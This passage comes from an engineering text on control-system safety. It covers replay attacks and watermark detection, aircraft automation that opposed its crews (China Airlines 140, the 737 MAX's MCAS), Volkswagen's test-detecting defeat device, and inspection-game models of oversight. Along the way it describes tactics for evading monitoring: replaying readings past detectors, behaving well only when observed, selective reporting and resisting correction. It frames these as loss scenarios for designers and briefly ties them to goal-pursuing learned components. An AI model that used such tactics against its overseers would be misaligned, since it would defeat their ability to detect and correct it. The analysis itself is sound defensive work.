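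It is also hard to tell how much of this a designer would have found in advance. Nourian and Madnick already knew what Stuxnet had done, and four of their five broad threats describe it. They argue that FMEA would have missed the malicious speed commands because every sensor was healthy, but they did not test this by giving a team the original design and asking it to try both methods. Their account of the attack also differs from Langner's in saying that Stuxnet recorded a full operating cycle and that most of the centrifuges broke down.

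### Why a replay passes the usual test

Control engineers have a standard way to compare readings with predictions. The controller predicts the next reading from the last reading and the command it has just sent. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one. Some difference is normal because of random disturbances. A detector squares each residual, divides the square by its normal average, adds up the results over a window of recent readings, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

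Take a vessel whose pressure should stay at a target. Let *x* be the deviation from the target, *u* the command and *w* a random disturbance, and let *k* count the readings:

*x*(*k*+1) = *x*(*k*) + *u*(*k*) + *w*(*k*)

Suppose the disturbance has a standard deviation of 2, so its average square is 4. For simplicity, assume the sensor is exact and the controller cancels the whole deviation each time, with *u*(*k*) = −*x*(*k*). The predicted deviation is always zero, so the residual is just the disturbance. Over a window of 50 readings, the detector's total averages 50. A threshold of about 76 gives a false alarm in 1% of windows.

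Now suppose an attacker replays a recording. The controller receives an old deviation, commands its opposite, predicts that the next deviation will be zero, and receives the next old deviation instead. The residual is an old disturbance, whose average square is again 4, so the detector still raises an alarm in only 1% of windows. The residual doesn't depend on the real pressure, which can therefore rise to any level without making alarms more frequent.

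*Active Detection against Replay Attack* (Liu, Mo and Johansson) gives the general condition under which a replay can escape detection. When the replay begins, the controller's predictions may not match the recording, and each prediction error affects the next one. If these errors shrink, the predictions come to match the recording, and the detector raises alarms only as often as it would without an attack. If they grow, the detector will eventually find the replay on its own. In the vessel, an error disappears after one reading, which helps the attacker.

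### Adding a small random signal

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a method, now usually called physical watermarking, for detecting replayed readings. The controller adds a small random signal to each command, and the detector checks whether the readings respond to it. Replayed readings cannot respond because they were recorded before the controller chose the signal.

In the vessel, the command becomes *u*(*k*) = −*x*(*k*) + *s*(*k*), where *s* is random with a standard deviation of 1. The controller cancels the old deviation as before, so it now predicts a deviation of *s*. If *s* is +1 and the disturbance is −0.5, an uncompromised sensor returns 0.5, and the residual is −0.5. A recording from a moment when *s* was −1 and the disturbance was also −0.5 returns −1.5, and the residual is −2.5.

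Over many readings, the average squared residual stays at 4 while the sensor's readings are genuine. During a replay it rises to 6, because the recording contains an old signal (adding 1) and lacks the new one (adding another 1).

The cost is that the controller disturbs its own process. The real deviation is now the disturbance plus the added signal, and its variance (its average square) rises from 4 to 5. The table gives the results for signals of different sizes, with the threshold always set for a 1% false-alarm rate:

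| Standard deviation of the added signal | Increase in pressure variance | Chance of detecting a replay in 50 readings | In 200 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 25% | 44% | 96% |
| 2 | 100% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A designer can therefore accept either worse control or slower detection. In this example, a signal with a standard deviation of 1 is probably adequate if the vessel can tolerate 200 readings at the wrong pressure, but not if it can tolerate only 50.

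For one variable, the general formula given by Liu and colleagues reduces to this:

extra cost = (*V* + *b*²*S*) × *q*

Here *q* is the variance of the added signal, *b* is how strongly a command affects the process, *V* is the weight given to the effort of commanding, and *S* is the cost of a deviation, including its later effects. In the vessel, *b* and *S* are 1 and *V* is 0, so a signal with variance 1 adds 1 to a cost of 4, which matches the 25% in the table. The added cost and the rise in the average squared residual are both proportional to *q*.

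The added signal reduces control quality all the time, while attacks are rare, so researchers have looked for versions that interfere less. Liu and colleagues describe one that adds the signal only periodically. Another disguises each sensor reading at the source and restores it on arrival, which does not reduce control quality when there is no attack. Somarakis, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems*, build the signal from the controller's estimate of the process, delayed by a random time. They tried it on a temperature-control example and think it may work better than the usual scheme, though they say it requires very involved analysis.

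All of this depends on the attacker not knowing the signal. In *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks*, Ahmed (2022) compares the signal to a nonce, a number that a security protocol uses once to show that a message is fresh. An attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the process could calculate the right response and send it instead. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show that ordinary residual tests can fail against an adversary with such a model and access to some of the channels. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports a similar criticism of the original watermark.

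At Natanz, the malware was inside the controller and could read every command. An added signal would probably still have exposed the pressure attack as the attackers wrote it, if a separate machine had generated the signal and checked the response. A much simpler test, checking the readings for exact repeats, might also have worked, because real sensor noise almost never repeats exactly and the recording repeated every 21 seconds. But the attackers put so much effort into concealment that they would probably have planned for either test if they had known about it.

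An alarm from any of these tests shows that the readings are false but doesn't give the true values, so the designer still has to decide what happens next. An operator who no longer trusts the pressure reading can usually shut off the gas, but the crew of an airliner with spoofed navigation signals have to keep flying and need another way to determine their position.

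## Finding where automation can work against its operators

False feedback is more dangerous when a computer can act on it directly. On a modern airliner, the pilots and several computers can move the same control surfaces and throttles, so a computer with a wrong process model can undo what the pilots are doing. The pilots may not know which computer is responsible, or even that a computer is acting.

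An analyst can look for such conflicts by listing every actuator that both people and automation can command, and asking four questions about each:

1. If they give opposite commands, who prevails?
2. Do the operators find out that the automation is moving the actuator, and why?
3. How do they disconnect the automation, and does this also undo what it has done?
4. Does the automation start again by itself?

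Operators do not always need to be able to override automation. Many aircraft have computers that block commands likely to cause a stall, and this has probably saved lives. Automation that overrides the crew is worrying when it acts on a sensor reading that may be false and the crew cannot easily recognize the problem or stop it.

The list should start from the actuators because functions are easy to overlook. In December 1991, Scandinavian Airlines flight 751, an MD-81, took off from Stockholm with ice on its wings. The ice broke off and damaged both engines, and the right one began to surge, meaning the airflow through it repeatedly broke down. The captain reduced its thrust, which is the usual remedy. An automatic thrust restoration function, intended for engine failures after takeoff, then advanced the throttles again. Swedish investigators found that nobody at the airline knew the function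 existed. Both engines failed less than 80 seconds after takeoff, and the plane came down in a field. All 129 people aboard survived. An analyst working from the airline's manuals would have missed the function, but asking the manufacturer what could move the throttles should have revealed it.

### China Airlines 140

The tail of an Airbus A300 controls pitch in two ways. The pilots' control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged flaps at the back of the tail. The whole tailplane, called the stabiliser, can also tilt slowly. Pilots call this trimming, and it spares them from constantly pushing or pulling on the wheel. A large tilt of the stabiliser can overpower the elevators.

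On 26 April 1994 the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 was flying an A300 by hand towards Nagoya, Japan. This sequence follows the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), in local time:

| Time | Crew | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | First officer triggers the go-around lever by mistake | Changes to go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, and adds thrust |
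| 20:14:18 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots | Autopilots start in go-around mode and tilt the stabiliser nose-up |
| 20:14:20 to 20:14:39 | First officer pushes the wheel forward and presses the trim switch three times | Stabiliser moves from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit |
| 20:14:49 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | Stabiliser stays at 12.3 degrees |
| 20:14:57 | Crew continue the approach | A stall-protection function, alpha floor, adds full thrust, which pushes the nose up |
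| 20:15:03 | Captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward | Aircraft still climbs |
| 20:15:11 | Captain decides to go around and adds thrust | Aircraft climbs steeply, reaching a pitch of over 52 degrees |

The aircraft stalled and crashed at about 20:15:45, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

The trim switch had no effect because the design disabled it while an autopilot was engaged. Pushing the wheel moved the elevators but did not cancel the autopilots' trim commands. The autopilots therefore treated the first officer's push as a disturbance, like a gust, and tilted the stabiliser to compensate.

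The crew knew the aircraft was in go-around mode. The captain pointed it out several times and told the first officer to disengage it. To do so, they had to select a new mode for both direction and vertical path. Pressing the landing mode button did not disengage go-around mode, and the investigators think this was the only button they tried. The stabiliser's position mattered more, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that no warning directly alerted the crew to it.

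Disconnecting the autopilots half a minute earlier might have been enough. By the time the first officer disconnected them, they had stopped opposing the crew but had left the stabiliser almost fully nose-up. He told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." This is why the third question has a second half.

Airbus had already issued a service bulletin describing a change to the flight computers that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. The bulletin was only "recommended", and China Airlines had not made the change. Airbus made it mandatory that December. Two weeks after the crash, Japan's aviation authority wrote to another A300 operator and cited cautions in the operating manual that described the hazard quite accurately. The hazard was therefore known, but avoiding it depended on pilots remembering those cautions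 at 500 feet.

Several of the twelve causes the Commission listed concern the crew, including poor coordination and the captain's late takeover. These findings seem fair, but the Commission also doubted that routine training could prepare crews for functions they rarely use, and it asked for a review of the design.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) was a software function on the Boeing 737 MAX that tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. A vane on each side of the nose measured this angle, called the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one vane at a time.

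Boeing first designed the function for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. The function activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, so Boeing extended the function to cover it. The engineers removed the g-force condition because g-forces are close to normal at low speed, and they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the stabiliser has less effect. After these changes, one faulty angle-of-attack vane could cause a movement about four times as large as the original limit.

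The limit applied to each activation, and there was no limit on the total. If a pilot pressed the trim switch on the control wheel, MCAS stopped. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, it could begin another 2.5 degrees if the vane still showed a high angle. Suppose the pilots restore *r* degrees after each activation. After *n* activations, the stabiliser has moved nose-down by

*n* × (2.5 − *r*) degrees

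If pilots restore only 2 of the 2.5 degrees after each activation, the shortfall reaches 2.5 degrees after five activations, the same as if they had left one activation uncorrected. There is no shortfall if they restore the full 2.5 degrees each time.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the wheel interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing left this protection out of MCAS because a pilot may well be pulling back during the manoeuvre MCAS was designed for. The remaining defence was a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the electric trim motor.

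Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The vane had also caused trouble on the previous flight, whose crew used the cutout switches and continued to their destination. Their entry in the defect log was incomplete and, according to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the fault remained. On flight 610, MCAS started when the crew retracted the flaps. The captain countered it with nose-up trim more than 20 times and mostly kept up. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the nose-down trim accumulated. All 189 people on board died.

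Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after only four MCAS commands. The first moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units (one unit is one degree). The crew trimmed back up slightly, and the second command moved it to 0.4. They trimmed up to 2.3 and turned off the electric trim motor with the cutout switches, so the third command had no effect. But the aircraft was flying very fast with takeoff thrust still set, and the first officer could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. The crew apparently switched the motor back on and trimmed up twice, very briefly. Five seconds after they released the trim switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser to 1.0, and the aircraft dived into the ground. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports 157 deaths.

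Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian authority named repeated MCAS commands based on a false angle of attack as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance. The objection has some merit, because less thrust would have made the trim wheel easier to turn. But the crew had used the cutout switches as Boeing advised, and then had only about three minutes to find out why this was not enough.

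### What the crews and the FAA knew

The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing reasoned that an unwanted activation would look like a runaway stabiliser, an emergency 737 pilots already trained for. However, a runaway stabiliser usually keeps moving, while MCAS stopped each time the pilots trimmed. The false vane reading also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed displays disagree. An alert that the vanes disagreed would have helped, but Boeing had discovered in 2017 that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, and had postponed the fix. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, pilots had received a bulletin about the cutout switches, and Boeing had told airlines what MCAS was.

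At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, but key certification engineers did not. The safety analysis those engineers had reviewed gave the old limit of 0.6 degrees. The FAA group that set pilot training did not know about the extension either. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX had asked this group to leave MCAS out of the manual. The pilot learned in a simulator in November 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed, but did not tell the group.

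In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

A committee of the House of Representatives blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) refers to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists pressure on Boeing to compete with a new Airbus model. In the control structure, the FAA was a controller that got its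 feedback largely from the company it controlled.

### False data and the flight computers

In October 2008 a Qantas A330, flight 72, was cruising over the Indian Ocean when one of its three air data units began sending brief, false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight computers could normally ignore a spike. But SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre, explains that the software could fail to filter out two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart, and would then command the aircraft to pitch down. The aircraft pitched down twice in under three minutes, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but this had no immediate effect. Airbus later redesigned the software that processed the readings.

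A JetBlue A320 cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet had a milder pitch-down on 30 October 2025. It lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a searchable copy of US investigation records. BEA, the French investigation agency, reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds. The agency thinks it probably occurred as control switched between two computers that move the elevators on the tail and the ailerons on the wings.

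On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data in these computers, and asked airlines to take immediate action. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft worldwide. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 American aircraft, but the FAA estimated that only about 550 might need the change. For most aircraft, the remedy was to return to the previous software version.

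The cause is less certain in official records than in Airbus's announcement. EASA, the European regulator, still calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" in its *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, and does not mention radiation. The US records refer to a concern about the software's design. SIDC found that no solar particle storm was in progress that day, and considers a cosmic ray more likely. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the software engineer Dewi Daniels (2026) suspects that the new version of the software added something that the other computers did not cross-check, but admits to guessing.

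In the JetBlue event, the pilots were not commanding the elevators, and the autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the error, so the automation was not really opposing its operators. Making the automation easier to disconnect would not have helped here, so an analyst needs more than that one remedy.

### Drawing both controllers

A diagram with the crew above the automation and the automation above the aircraft suggests that the crew's commands pass through the automation. For a shared actuator, the analyst should draw two controllers side by side, each with its own commands and feedback:

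```
+-------------+  engage, disconnect    +-------------+
| Flight crew | ---------------------> | Automation  |
|             | <--------------------- |             |
+-------------+     mode, warnings     +-------------+
   |       ^                              |       ^
commands feedback                      commands feedback
   v       |                              v       |
+----------------------------------------------------+
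|   Elevators, stabiliser and pitch of the aircraft  |
+----------------------------------------------------+
```

The two feedback arrows can carry different information. On Lion Air 610, MCAS received only the false reading from the vane, while the pilots could also see the horizon and feel the pull on the wheel. The horizontal arrows, between the automation and its operators, are often the weakest part. MCAS had no channel for informing the crew, and the crew could disconnect it only indirectly, by cutting off the motor it used.

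The analyst then writes each unsafe control action with the other controller's command as part of the context:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Trims nose-up while the crew hold the elevators nose-down | China Airlines 140 |
| Crew | Disconnect the autopilot without trimming the stabiliser back | China Airlines 140 |
| Alpha floor | Adds full thrust while the stabiliser is almost fully nose-up | China Airlines 140 |
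| MCAS | Trims nose-down again after the crew have corrected it, while the true angle of attack is normal | Both 737 MAX accidents |
| Crew | Stop trimming before the stabiliser is back where it was | Both 737 MAX accidents |
| Crew | Turn electric trim back on while the vane reading is still false | Ethiopian 302 |
| Thrust restoration | Advances the throttles after the crew have reduced thrust on a surging engine | Scandinavian 751 |

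Releasing a trim switch a little early is unsafe only because another controller is about to use the same stabiliser. An analyst who studied the crew alone would miss the hazard. The alpha floor entry involves a third controller, so it is worth checking for more than two controllers.

Boeing's safety assessment considered unwanted MCAS activation, including repeated activation, and rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The engineers reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would hold the nose up with the wheel and trim fully back each time. In terms of the formula, they assumed that *r* was always 2.5. They also assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds, although one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in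 2019 that the simulator tests for the assessment had moved the stabiliser but had not reproduced a failed vane and all the warnings it causes.

The assessment's main gap was in how it treated the behaviour of the other controller, the crew. A diagram with two controllers would have helped only if someone had then asked why a crew might trim back too little. Possible answers, such as that a stall warning distracted them or that they didn't know the function would activate again, are ordinary loss scenarios. They are easy to write down in hindsight, and no team seems to have tried the two-controller diagram on the original design without knowing about the crashes.

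### Telling persistence from strategy

Someone who saw only the recorded trim movements could think MCAS was an opponent. It stopped when the pilots resisted, then pushed the nose down again after they let go. The autopilots at Nagoya could give a similar impression, because they moved the stabiliser nose-up while the first officer pushed the other way.

Automation is strategic if its behaviour depends on how it predicts the crew will respond. To test for this, the analyst keeps the sensor readings and switch positions the same, changes only what the automation has grounds to predict about the crew's response, and asks whether it would have behaved differently.

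MCAS did not predict what the crew would do. Its program used the angle of attack, speed, flap position, the autopilot's status and the trim switch. It would have waited the same five seconds whether the pilots were about to reach for the cutout switches or had never heard of them. Pressing the trim switch stopped it, but it did not anticipate that command. A strategic version might have kept each movement too small for the crew to notice, so that they left the motor on.

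Persistence alone doesn't show that a component has a goal, because a fixed rule with an unchanging input also produces it. MCAS kept giving the same command because the vane reading stayed false. On Ethiopian 302, it issued a third command even though the motor was disconnected and the command could not work. This is fairly weak evidence that MCAS was only following a fixed rule, since it had no other actuator. A goal-directed component with several ways to lower the nose would have tried another.

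The Nagoya autopilots are harder to classify. They adjusted their commands when the aircraft departed from their target, the go-around climb, and some people would call that target a goal. Whether or not it was one, the autopilots did not oppose the pilots strategically, because they had no representation of what the pilots knew or would do next. A gust with the same effect on the aircraft would have produced the same trim.

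For conventional software, engineers can often apply the test by searching the design for any input or stored value that represents the operators' likely response. If they find one, they can run pairs of simulations that differ only in that value. A learned controller may contain no labelled value of this kind, which makes the test much harder to apply to a component that pursues its own goals.

A positive result does not by itself show that the automation is working against its operators. A car that brakes earlier when a camera shows a drowsy driver is also acting on a prediction of how the driver will respond, and most people would want it to. The analyst needs to check whether the change in behavior makes it harder for the operators to notice or correct what the automation does. A negative result applies only to the predictions the engineers tried.

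Whether a component can seek other ways to reach a goal affects how far engineers can trust a repair. Before the 737 MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, to activate only once for each high reading, and to leave the pilots enough elevator control to overcome it. Engineers still had to check these changes for new faults, but they did not have to worry that MCAS would search for another way to push the nose down.

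## Modelling a component that pursues its own goals

STAMP's control structures include many companies, departments and employees that, unlike MCAS, often have their own goals. The hierarchies in Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* run from a legislature through regulators and company managers down to the machinery.

The usual diagram shows a company below a regulator much as it shows a tank below a supervisor, receiving commands and returning feedback. The company also has a process model, but only of what it controls, such as its factories and products. The diagram has no place for what the company believes about the regulator, what the company wants, or how it decides what to report. Leveson and Thomas warn that a controlled component may disobey, but an analyst needs that information to work out when it would.

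### Extending the control loop

Take a regulator that tests the exhaust of new cars and a company that makes them. The analyst can extend the loop in three steps:

1. Give the controlled process a goal. It should be something the analyst can check, such as sales, bonuses or overtime pay. The analyst writes down what the company gains by keeping to the limit and what it gains by exceeding it.
2. Give it a model of its controller. This covers what the company knows about the rules, when and how the regulator tests, which results lead to action, and how the regulator has reacted before.
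3. Let it choose its feedback. For each channel, the analyst asks whether the company could send false information, leave something out, or behave differently while the regulator is measuring.

```
+----------------------------------------+
| Controller                             |
|   model of the controlled process      |
+----------------------------------------+
        |                       ^
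 commands, rules,         feedback that the
 tests, penalties         process has chosen
        v                       |
+----------------------------------------+
| Controlled process                     |
|   its own goal                         |
|   model of the controller              |
|   choice of what to do and report      |
+----------------------------------------+
```

Unlike a tank, which responds only to the commands that reach it, a company also responds to the regulator's rule for choosing commands, including tests the regulator has never run and fines it has never imposed. If the regulator changes the rule, the company may behave differently even if the next command is the same.

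Modelling every box this way would make most diagrams unusable. It is probably enough to start with components that both benefit from a hazard and supply the feedback about it.

### The loss scenarios this adds

The extended loop suggests at least five kinds of loss scenario:

| Scenario | What the process does | Part of the loop at fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying only when observed | Keeps to the limit during a test and exceeds it afterwards | Feedback | A car cleans its exhaust fully only on a test bench |
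| Selective reporting | Sends true information but omits what matters | Feedback | An application describes a car's emission controls and leaves out one piece of software |
| Waiting | Obeys until the controls weaken | Controlled process | A factory breaks its limits once the year's only inspection is over |
| Influencing the rules | Persuades the controller to adopt a weaker rule | Controller | Boeing's pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual |
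| Resisting correction | Accepts an order, then delays it or carries it out in name only | Command path | A recall does not bring emissions down |

All five fit into Thomas's four classes of scenario, and each has an innocent counterpart. For example, someone may leave software out of an application by oversight. To distinguish the deliberate version from the innocent one, the analyst can include in each scenario the gain and the knowledge it depends on, such as "the company sells more cars this way, and it knows the test schedule in advance". This also suggests defences, because the scenario no longer works if the regulator can remove either the gain or the knowledge.

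### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

In a 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that it had designed diesel cars to meet US emissions limits only when they were being tested. In 2006 its engineers were designing a 2-litre diesel for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) were about to take effect. Their supervisors realised that they could not design an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough customers, so the engineers wrote software to detect the official test.

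In that test, the car runs on rollers (a dynamometer) through a published sequence of speeds called a drive cycle. When the software recognised the cycle, the car switched to a "dyno" mode that met the limit. Otherwise it ran in a "street" mode, with NOx emissions of up to 35 times the limit. The extended loop looks like this:

| Part of the loop | In the emissions case |
|---|---|
| Controllers | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board |
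| Commands | Emission limits, and certificates without which the company cannot sell a car |
| Controlled process | Volkswagen, and through it the cars |
| Goal of the process | To sell diesel cars in the United States |
| Its model of the controllers | They test on rollers, with a drive cycle that anyone can look up |
| The feedback it chose | Laboratory results from dyno mode, and applications that did not mention the software |
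| The controllers' process model | The cars meet the limit |
| Unsafe control action | The regulators certify cars that exceed the limit on the road |

The laboratory instruments measured the car accurately during the test, but their readings were a very poor guide to how it behaved the rest of the time. Nobody had replayed a recording or altered a sensor, as the attackers did at Natanz, so checks on whether the readings were genuine would have found nothing wrong.

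Volkswagen also improved the software after parts failed in customers' cars in 2012. The engineers suspected that some cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They made the cars start in street mode and added a check for steering wheel movement, because nobody turns the wheel during a dynamometer test. The company installed this update in existing cars during maintenance and described it as an improvement. Regulators would normally have welcomed an update as a way to correct a fault.

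The software was no more strategic than MCAS, because the company, not the software, predicted what a regulator would do. The Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment*, which contains allegations and not admitted facts, describes a supervisor's memorandum from May 2014 that assumed the authorities would test for such software. An analyst who modelled only the car would have found suspicious code, but would have needed to include the company to explain why the code kept improving.

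### What the road tests found

In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University (2014) used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. They drove the cars over five routes in California, on motorways, in cities and in the hills. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

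| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another make) | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory, even though its engine was already warm on the road and a cold engine usually emits more. The researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to these three cars. But the software detected laboratory tests by the published drive cycle and a steering wheel that never moved, and neither was present on the road.

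More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator puts the chance that a model has such software at 5%. Honest and cheating cars both pass in the laboratory, so a pass is no reason to change the estimate, and after ten more passes it is still 5%. Now suppose that a cheating car far exceeds the limit on the road 95% of the time, and an honest one 10% of the time. After one such result, the probability of cheating is

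(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 33%

and after two independent ones it is 83%.

Asking the company was no more informative than repeating the test. After the study, Volkswagen's supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and for more than a year the company gave regulators false explanations and supposed fixes. In March 2015 the California regulator asked whether Audi's 3-litre diesels had the same problem. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, said they did not, and the regulator approved the cars the next day, although they also had a defeat device.

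After the road results, the regulators ran their own tests, asked increasingly specific questions, and threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which put Volkswagen's sales at risk. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against instructions, told the California Air Resources Board that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted this two weeks later. On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation, and the California board announced in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* that both agencies were investigating. By then the company had sold about 585,000 affected cars in the United States, including some Porsches.

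The EPA also wrote to all carmakers that it was adding tests for defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act* (2015). The letter may have mattered as much as the tests, because it changed every carmaker's model of its controller, the EPA.

### Principals and agents

Economists call this kind of relationship a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer or a regulator, depends on an agent that has different interests and knows things the principal does not. The agent may hide what it does (moral hazard) or what it already knows when the relationship begins (adverse selection). The regulators had both problems with Volkswagen, since they could not see how the cars ran on the road and did not know that the supervisors had given up on meeting the limit. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value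 Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the same framework to AI systems.

One common remedy is to reward results. A factory owner can pay workers for each sound part, but a regulator that rewards low emissions in laboratory tests may get low emissions only in those tests. Another common remedy is monitoring, which costs money. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studies an employee who can work or shirk and an employer who can inspect or not. Their combined payoff is highest when the employee works and the employer does not inspect, but this outcome is unstable because an employee who expects no inspection has a reason to shirk.

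### The inspection game

Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace the study of such games to arms control in the 1960s. In the simplest version, a company complies or violates and a regulator inspects or does not, each without knowing the other's choice. Suppose that an inspection always detects a violation and stops the harm, and that the payoffs are as follows:

| | Company complies | Company violates |
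|---|---|---|
| **Regulator inspects** | Regulator −1, company 0 | Regulator −1, company −4 |
| **Regulator does not inspect** | Regulator 0, company 0 | Regulator −10, company +1 |

The regulator loses 1 when it inspects and 10 when it misses a violation. The company gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the regulator always inspects, the company complies and the inspections are wasted, but if the regulator stops, the company violates and the regulator wants to inspect again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that when preferences are circular like this, the equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random with particular probabilities, so that neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

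Let *p* be the probability of an inspection. If the company violates, it can expect

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*

Complying gives the component a payoff of 0, so it is indifferent between complying and violating when *p* = 0.2. It would always violate if *p* were lower and never violate if *p* were higher.

Let *q* be the probability of a violation. Not inspecting costs the regulator 10*q* on average, and inspecting costs 1. The regulator is indifferent when *q* = 0.1. With *g* for the company's gain, *L* for its loss when caught, *c* for the cost of an inspection and *D* for the damage from a missed violation, the general formulas are

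*p* = *g* / (*g* + *L*) and *q* = *c* / *D*

The penalty *L* appears only in the formula for inspections. If a government raises it, the inspection rate falls and the violation rate does not change:

| Cost to the company of being caught | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Violations that go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |

The last column is also a share of all periods. At the old inspection rate, a higher penalty would make the company comply. The regulator would then be wasting its inspections, so it would cut them until the company was willing to violate again. The regulator's total cost averages 1 in every row because its savings on inspections equal its losses from the extra missed violations. Cheaper inspections do reduce violations. If an inspection cost 0.5, the violation rate would be 5%.

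Tsebelis (1990) used a game like this to argue that, under a wide variety of conditions, harsher penalties have no effect on crime. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested the prediction in the laboratory and found that inspectors did inspect less when punishments were higher, as the model predicts. It is less clear that violations stay the same, because real people do not reason as strategically as the players in the model.

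*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, a working paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. For example, if the regulator kept the fine, a higher fine would give it more reason to inspect. The violation rate would then be *c* / (*D* + *L*), which falls from 7.1% to 5.3% when the fine rises from 4 to 9.

The formulas also assume that an inspection always detects a violation. If it does so only with probability *d*, the company is indifferent when *p* × *d* = 0.2. With *d* = 0.5, the regulator has to inspect 40% of the time, and with *d* below 0.2, even constant inspection would not deter the company. Volkswagen's software reduced *d* to nearly zero for the laboratory test.

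### Announcing the inspections, and waiting for them to end

The result about penalties depends on the regulator being free to cut its inspections. Avenhaus and colleagues also consider a regulator that announces an inspection rate and commits to it. In the example, if the regulator commits to a rate of 21%, the company expects to lose 0.05 by violating, so it complies. The regulator's average loss is then 0.21, compared with 1 before. A higher penalty now reduces the inspection rate needed for compliance, to just over 10% at a penalty of 9. The commitment is hard to keep, because the inspections will find no violations year after year and someone will propose cutting them to save money.

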